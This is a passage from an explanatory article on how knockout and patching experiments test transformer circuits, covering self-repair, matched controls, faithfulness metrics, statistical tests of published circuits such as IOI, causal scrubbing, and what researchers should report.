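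Patrawala and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. The two families in which they found no systematic correction between neighbouring layers, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, both include dropout in their design. Dropout may discourage a layer from relying on the exact output of the one before it. But Patrawala and colleagues offer dropout only as a possible reason, and these models differ from the others in more than dropout. A proper test would train two models that differ only in whether they use dropout and measure both kinds of compensation, which none of these studies did.

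McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may have its own "natural dropout". If weight updates occasionally break a component, a model with backups would suffer less while it recovers. They have no direct evidence that components break in this way.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that backups may result from how the model works normally. Each layer may refine a current guess at the next token, held in the residual stream, and several heads could be able to perform the same task. The first head to detect that the task is needed would perform it and leave a signal that it is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing too, so a later head performs the task. They report similar heads in different layers as evidence, but still regard the idea as speculative.

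Some self-repair can be explained without assuming that training favoured robustness. Rescaling follows from the normalisation step, which the model has for other reasons. Opposing heads can also be useful in the intact model. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers keep the model from becoming too confident, which would limit the loss when it is wrong. If an opposing head depends on another head's output, it will subtract less when that head is removed.

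## How can a knockout result be checked?

If a model does worse on a set of texts after researchers replace a signal, its predictions on those texts depended on that signal in some way. But the signal may not have carried anything specific to the task. It may have included a constant that later components need for almost any prediction, or the replacement may have introduced misleading information. A drop in performance also doesn't show whether the model has another way to do the task, and the absence of a drop can mean that a backup mechanism compensated.

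Removing a signal and restoring it test different claims. Suppose two heads each send a later head a signal about which name to avoid, and either signal is enough. Removing one leaves the answer correct, but adding either one to a run on an altered prompt restores the right answer. If the later head needs both signals, removing either one makes the answer wrong, and restoring one alone has no effect. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) distinguishes four tests of a circuit along these lines.

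| Prompt | Signals replaced | Source of the replacements | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The circuit's | Altered prompt | The model fails |
| Original | All others | Altered prompt | The model still succeeds |
| Altered | The circuit's | Original prompt | The original answer returns |
| Altered | All others | Original prompt | The original answer stays absent |

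Restoring a whole head is a loose test of a set of connections because the head then sends its original signal along all its connections, including those outside the circuit. Replacing every connection outside the circuit avoids this problem.

### Matched controls

Researchers check whether a group of heads is special by comparing the effect of removing it with the effect of removing random groups. If the random groups are poorly matched to it, an ordinary group can look important. Suppose a model has 12 layers of 12 heads. Removing any head in layer 0 raises the loss by 0.3 nats, removing any other head raises it by 0.02, and the effects add up. A researcher suspects that four heads in layer 0 handle a particular task.

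| Heads removed | Average rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| The four suspected heads | 1.20 |
| Four random heads from the whole model | 0.17 |
| Four random heads from layer 0 | 1.20 |

The group seems seven times as important as chance would predict when compared with random heads from the whole model, but it is no more important than heads from the same layer. The choice of control also mattered when Wang tested a group of heads in Pythia 2.8B. Removing the group did far more damage than removing random heads from outside it, but only slightly more than removing random heads matched by layer.

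The control should also remove a signal of similar size. Removing a long vector can noticeably strengthen all the other signals through the normalisation step, and a control that removes short vectors would not reproduce this side effect. For a single connection, a good control cuts a connection into the same input of the same reader from another writer that is in the same layer as the original writer and has an output of similar length.

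Wang and Xu used five random sets, which is too few for a firm conclusion. With 19 sets, the chance that an ordinary group does more damage than all of them falls to one in twenty.

Researchers need a second measure, such as the loss on ordinary text, to check whether the damage is limited to one ability, because even a well-matched control doesn't show this. When Wang deleted two directions in Pythia 160M, for instance, this measure showed that the model had lost much more than the ability to copy. A related task with the same sentence format can reveal narrower side effects.

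### How scores depend on the method

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the knockout method as well as on the circuit. Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers have to make:

- how finely they divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether they replace a component's whole output, one connection or an entire path
- which replacement value they use
- which token positions they alter
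- whether they damage a normal run or repair an altered one
- whether they act on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit, changing parts of the original test. In the original study, Wang and colleagues kept each head only at the positions where it performs its function in the circuit, and replaced everything else with averages over sentences with three different names. The circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

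| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Keep only the circuit's connections instead of its whole heads | Much higher |
| Use resampled signals instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so when keeping connections |
| Ignore which positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more altered sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences in which the right name comes second | Higher than when it comes first |
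| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The first change matters most, because the original study describes its circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. When Miller and colleagues tested the circuit in that form, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on the first and 2 on the second. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives the circuit a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. If the model's logit difference on some sentence is only 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that sentence alone scores 20,000%.

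Miller and colleagues found outliers of this size in the real data. Even the middle half of the sentences spread over as much as 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting on some sentences and falling short on others. The researchers recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

Their test of a circuit in Pythia 2.8B shows how a replacement can add a wrong answer instead of just removing the right one. The model has to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Replacing all the model's signals with averages gave roughly that result. Replacing them with signals from a prompt about another athlete gave 0%, because that athlete always played a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% with this replacement. (The researchers who proposed it wanted to find where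 the model recalls the fact, and did not claim to have found the full circuit.)

The right circuit sometimes depends on what replaces a connection's signal. Miller and colleagues examined models made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly how the model works. One such model calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". One connection from its input to an attention head carries only information about position. Setting that signal to zero destroys the information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing the signal with one from another text changes nothing because the positions are the same, so by this test the connection is unnecessary.

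A mismatch between ablation types distorted an earlier comparison of search methods. Conmy and colleagues scored methods that use resampling against a circuit that is correct only for zero ablation, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that is correct for resampling, and adapted two of the three methods to work on connections. All three then found the circuit perfectly.

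The measure of performance can also hide important components. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran GPT-2 small on altered IOI sentences and restored the original output of one head at a time. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Restoring a negative name mover should make the right name less likely, but on the altered sentences the model already gave that name an average probability of only 0.03, so the probability had almost no room to fall. Restoring head 11.10, a negative name mover, lowered it by 0.022, just short of the 0.027 needed, so the head didn't count as important.

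With three unrelated names, the starting probability was only 0.0005. It had almost no room to fall, so measuring probability missed both negative name movers. Measuring the logit difference, which has no lower limit, detected both, so Zhang and Nanda recommend it over probability.

Their results also depended on which words they altered. They missed most of the name movers when they altered the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead. Each alteration removes different information and so reveals the heads that handle it.

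The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025 uses the same prompts, replacements and measures for all methods. Their scores can therefore be compared, but they still apply to only one kind of knockout.

### Completeness and minimality

Faithfulness can't detect missing duplicates. In Wang and colleagues' imagined model with two identical circuits, a description of just one is perfectly faithful. They therefore added a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to respond in the same way to further damage. For any set $K$ of the circuit's parts, the incompleteness score is

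$$\big|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference, $C\setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$, and $M\setminus K$ is the full model without $K$. In the example with two identical circuits, let $K$ be the whole of the circuit that the researchers found. Nothing is left of their circuit, but the full model still works, so the score is large.

A circuit is complete only if the score is small for every possible $K$. The IOI circuit has 26 heads, which can form about 67 million sets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. They then built sets by repeatedly adding the head that raised the score most. These sets scored up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete. Most of them mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them.

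A smaller circuit shows why the extra test is useful. Wang and colleagues made it by leaving out the backup and negative name movers and some of the weaker heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away, so the smaller circuit is better by faithfulness alone. But when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the smaller circuit responded differently from the model, while the 26-head circuit did not. Under the more thorough search, both circuits were about equally incomplete.

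Minimality, the third criterion, is meant to catch parts that do nothing. Removing each part separately would wrongly reject duplicates, so Wang and colleagues allow other parts to be missing. For each head $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other heads for which

$$\big|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)\big|$$

is large. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. This is a lenient test, because the researchers could choose a different $K$ for each head, and 1% is less than 0.04.

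Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict when the model would fail. If the model avoids whichever name occurs twice, repeating the correct name should lead to mistakes. They therefore inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. As a control, they used John's name in the inserted sentence instead.

| Sentences | Logit difference | Model prefers the wrong name |
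|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Right name repeated | 1.23 | 23.4% |
| Wrong name repeated again | 3.64 | 0.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence as the cause. This check needs no knockout, so it avoids the problems of choosing a replacement. But it mainly supports the general idea that the model detects repeated names. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

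### Statistical tests of published circuits

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) developed statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two come from Tracr models, whose correct circuits are known. The others are the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, an induction circuit in a small two-layer model, and a circuit that predicts argument names in the description of a Python function (the docstring task).

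Three strict tests compare a circuit with an ideal:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit should outperform the full model on about half of the prompts. The researchers allow a margin of 10 percentage points either way.
- **Independence:** With the circuit removed, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the intact model's score. The researchers measure how closely the two sets of scores are related, then shuffle one set many times to see how strong a relationship arises by chance.
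- **Minimality:** Every connection should matter more than an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant connection matters, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and then cut one of the new connections. They repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times and compare the results with the effect of cutting each real connection.

Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with 100 random ones. In the sufficiency test, the circuit should match the full model more closely than at least 90% of random circuits do. In the partial necessity test, removing the circuit should do more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits of the same size. The researchers can be 95% confident of either result only if it holds in at least 96 of the 100 comparisons.

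| Test | Tracr circuits | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Partial necessity, against circuits from the rest of the model | Not reported | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against circuits from the whole model | Not reported | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

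(For the docstring circuit, the main results list a pass on minimality, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections matter more than irrelevant ones.)

All four circuits from trained models failed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit beat the model on 24% of prompts, the docstring circuit on 10%, the Greater-Than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%. The test counts wins without considering their size, so a circuit that is always very slightly worse than the model fails, but a circuit with large errors can pass if half of them are in its favour.

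The induction circuit passed the test for independence, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Shi and colleagues used only 40 sequences. With too little data, a test can miss a real relationship, and they acknowledge that they did not measure how often their tests do so.

The IOI circuit passed Wang and colleagues' original minimality test but failed Shi and colleagues' test. The original test removed heads, while the later one cut connections. The tests also treat redundancy differently. Shi and colleagues cut one connection at a time and left the rest of the circuit in place, so a connection with a duplicate looks unnecessary. When they removed the least important connections together, the IOI circuit could lose about 20% of its connections, and the Greater-Than circuit about 50%, with little change in faithfulness.

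The circuits did well on the sufficiency test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. But an imperfect circuit can also do well in this comparison, because a random circuit probably breaks some essential route even if it keeps most of the connections.

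In the partial necessity tests, Shi and colleagues replaced signals with ones from altered prompts and found that removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. When every signal comes from the altered prompt, the model gives its normal answer to that prompt. Replacing only the circuit's signals gives later components a mixture of signals from two prompts, which may push the answer further from the original. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the signals with zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

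### Causal scrubbing

Most knockouts test whether a part matters without testing what it does. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, introduced in 2022, tests both. It replaces every signal that an explanation treats as interchangeable:

1. Write down which paths through the model matter and what each part along them computes.
2. Give each path its own copy of the input, so that it can receive a different text from the others.
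3. Feed random texts into the paths that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
4. For a part that supposedly computes some feature, use a random text with the same value of that feature.
5. Compare the model's loss with its normal loss.

For example, if a part is thought to detect whether a number is even, researchers can replace its output on 62 with its output on 14, since both are even. If this changes the model's answer, the part must be doing something else as well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' test of induction is a simpler version, in which a path either matters or doesn't.

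The Redwood researchers tried causal scrubbing on a model with three layers of two heads each. The model reads up to 40 parentheses and decides whether they are balanced, as in "(())". A sequence is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and if, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. The researchers believed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 check the first condition and head 2.1 checks the second. They rescaled the loss so that the intact model scores 100% and a model whose outputs are randomly shuffled among the sequences scores 0%.

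| Explanation tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check the totals, and head 2.1 does the running check | 88% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first parenthesis is an opening one | 93% |
| In addition, these two heads get the totals from head 0.0 | 88% |
| Head 2.1 combines separate checks at each position | 77% |
| The same, with a more accurate account of what head 0.0 computes | 84% |
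| The detailed accounts combined | 72% |

These high scores are measured against a very weak baseline. Shuffling the model's outputs gives a loss of 4.30 nats because the shuffled outputs are confident and often wrong. About 26% of the sequences are balanced, so a model that always gives a probability of 26% would have a loss of only 0.57 nats, or a score of about 87%. The combined explanation has a loss of 1.22 nats, which is worse than this fixed guess. The researchers defended the explanation by pointing out that the scrubbed model is overconfident, so adjusting its confidence would probably lower the loss considerably. Still, a score like this should be reported with the score of a simple baseline.

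Causal scrubbing can also miss errors when two features usually occur together. The first explanation scored 88% even though it left out the check on the first parenthesis. Similarly, the explanation that heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on head 0.0 scored 88%, but replacing head 0.0's output with its output on a random sequence still gave 84%. Only the four-point difference supports the claim about head 0.0.

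A more detailed explanation can score better for the wrong reason. The researchers split each input to head 2.1 into several parts and drew each part from a different sequence. This raised the score from 77% to 84%, although a more specific claim should be harder to satisfy. Some inputs contained hints of imbalance the explanation had overlooked, and mixing parts from different sequences diluted those hints. The researchers suggest letting a critic choose any replacements the explanation allows, including taking all the parts from one sequence, which would bring the score back down.

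The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues did not include full tests of this kind in their experiments.

### States the model never meets

A common objection to knockouts is that they put the model into states that never occur in normal use. A later head may fail because its input is unlike any it received during training, even if the missing signal was unimportant.

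Zhang and Nanda found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small. They altered the second "John" in an IOI sentence either by adding random noise to its embedding or by replacing it with "Mary". On normal sentences, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. With "Mary" in place of "John", they did the same for the new correct name, so the mechanism still worked normally. With noise, they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other.

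The researchers then restored the original values of the S-inhibition heads. This recovered the full logit difference after the name replacement but only about half of it after the noise, which suggests that the noise had also disrupted other parts. Head 0.10, which helps with the task, appeared harmful in the noise experiment. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They added the noise at the input, but they point out that the same concern applies to any intervention that creates unfamiliar states.

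One way to avoid unnatural vectors is resampling, which replaces a component's output with one it produced on a different input. But the replacement can still give later components wrong information about the current input. Li and Janson estimate that this accounts for about four fifths of the damage from resampling a typical component in GPT-2 small.

A second reply is optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the least harmful constant. This limits the harm done by an unfamiliar state but doesn't rule out such a state, because the constant can be a vector that the component never produces.

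A third reply is to make the intervention small. For example, Franco and Crovella's local removals barely changed the direction of the residual stream but still changed the logit difference. The reading head's input then stays close to normal, so gross disruption is unlikely to explain the result. However, small interventions can miss a signal whose loss matters only when most of it is removed. They also test only a few directions rather than the whole connection.

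A knockout that puts the model in an unfamiliar state can still be informative. If a later head relies on a constant signal, removing it reveals a real dependence, even though the signal is never absent in normal use. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the replacement according to the question. Zeros suit a study that includes how the model recognises that a name should come next, while averages that preserve the rest of the computation suit a study of only how it chooses between the names. A result that holds for several replacements is more convincing, because zeros, averages and resampled signals disrupt the model's computation in different ways.

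### What to report

Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their procedure precisely and decide what task they expect the circuit to do. For a knockout of one or more connections, someone repeating the experiment would need to know:

- **The model:** its exact version, and any change to its weights, such as folding in the normalisation.
- **The cut:** the writer, the reader, the input (queries, keys or values) and the token positions.
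- **The replacement:** its type, the texts it came from and, for an average, the number of texts.
- **What could respond:** whether the heads and MLPs between writer and reader were free to change, whether later components were, and whether the normalisation was recomputed.
- **The texts:** how many there were, and whether the researchers chose the connection using the same ones. A connection picked for its large effect on one set of texts will usually have a smaller effect on another.
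- **The measure:** its definition, the order of averaging, the intact model's score and the spread across texts.
- **The controls:** the number of random cuts, how they were matched, the result of each, and the damage to ordinary text.
- **The code:** including the random seeds, which Wang fixed in the code he released with his map.
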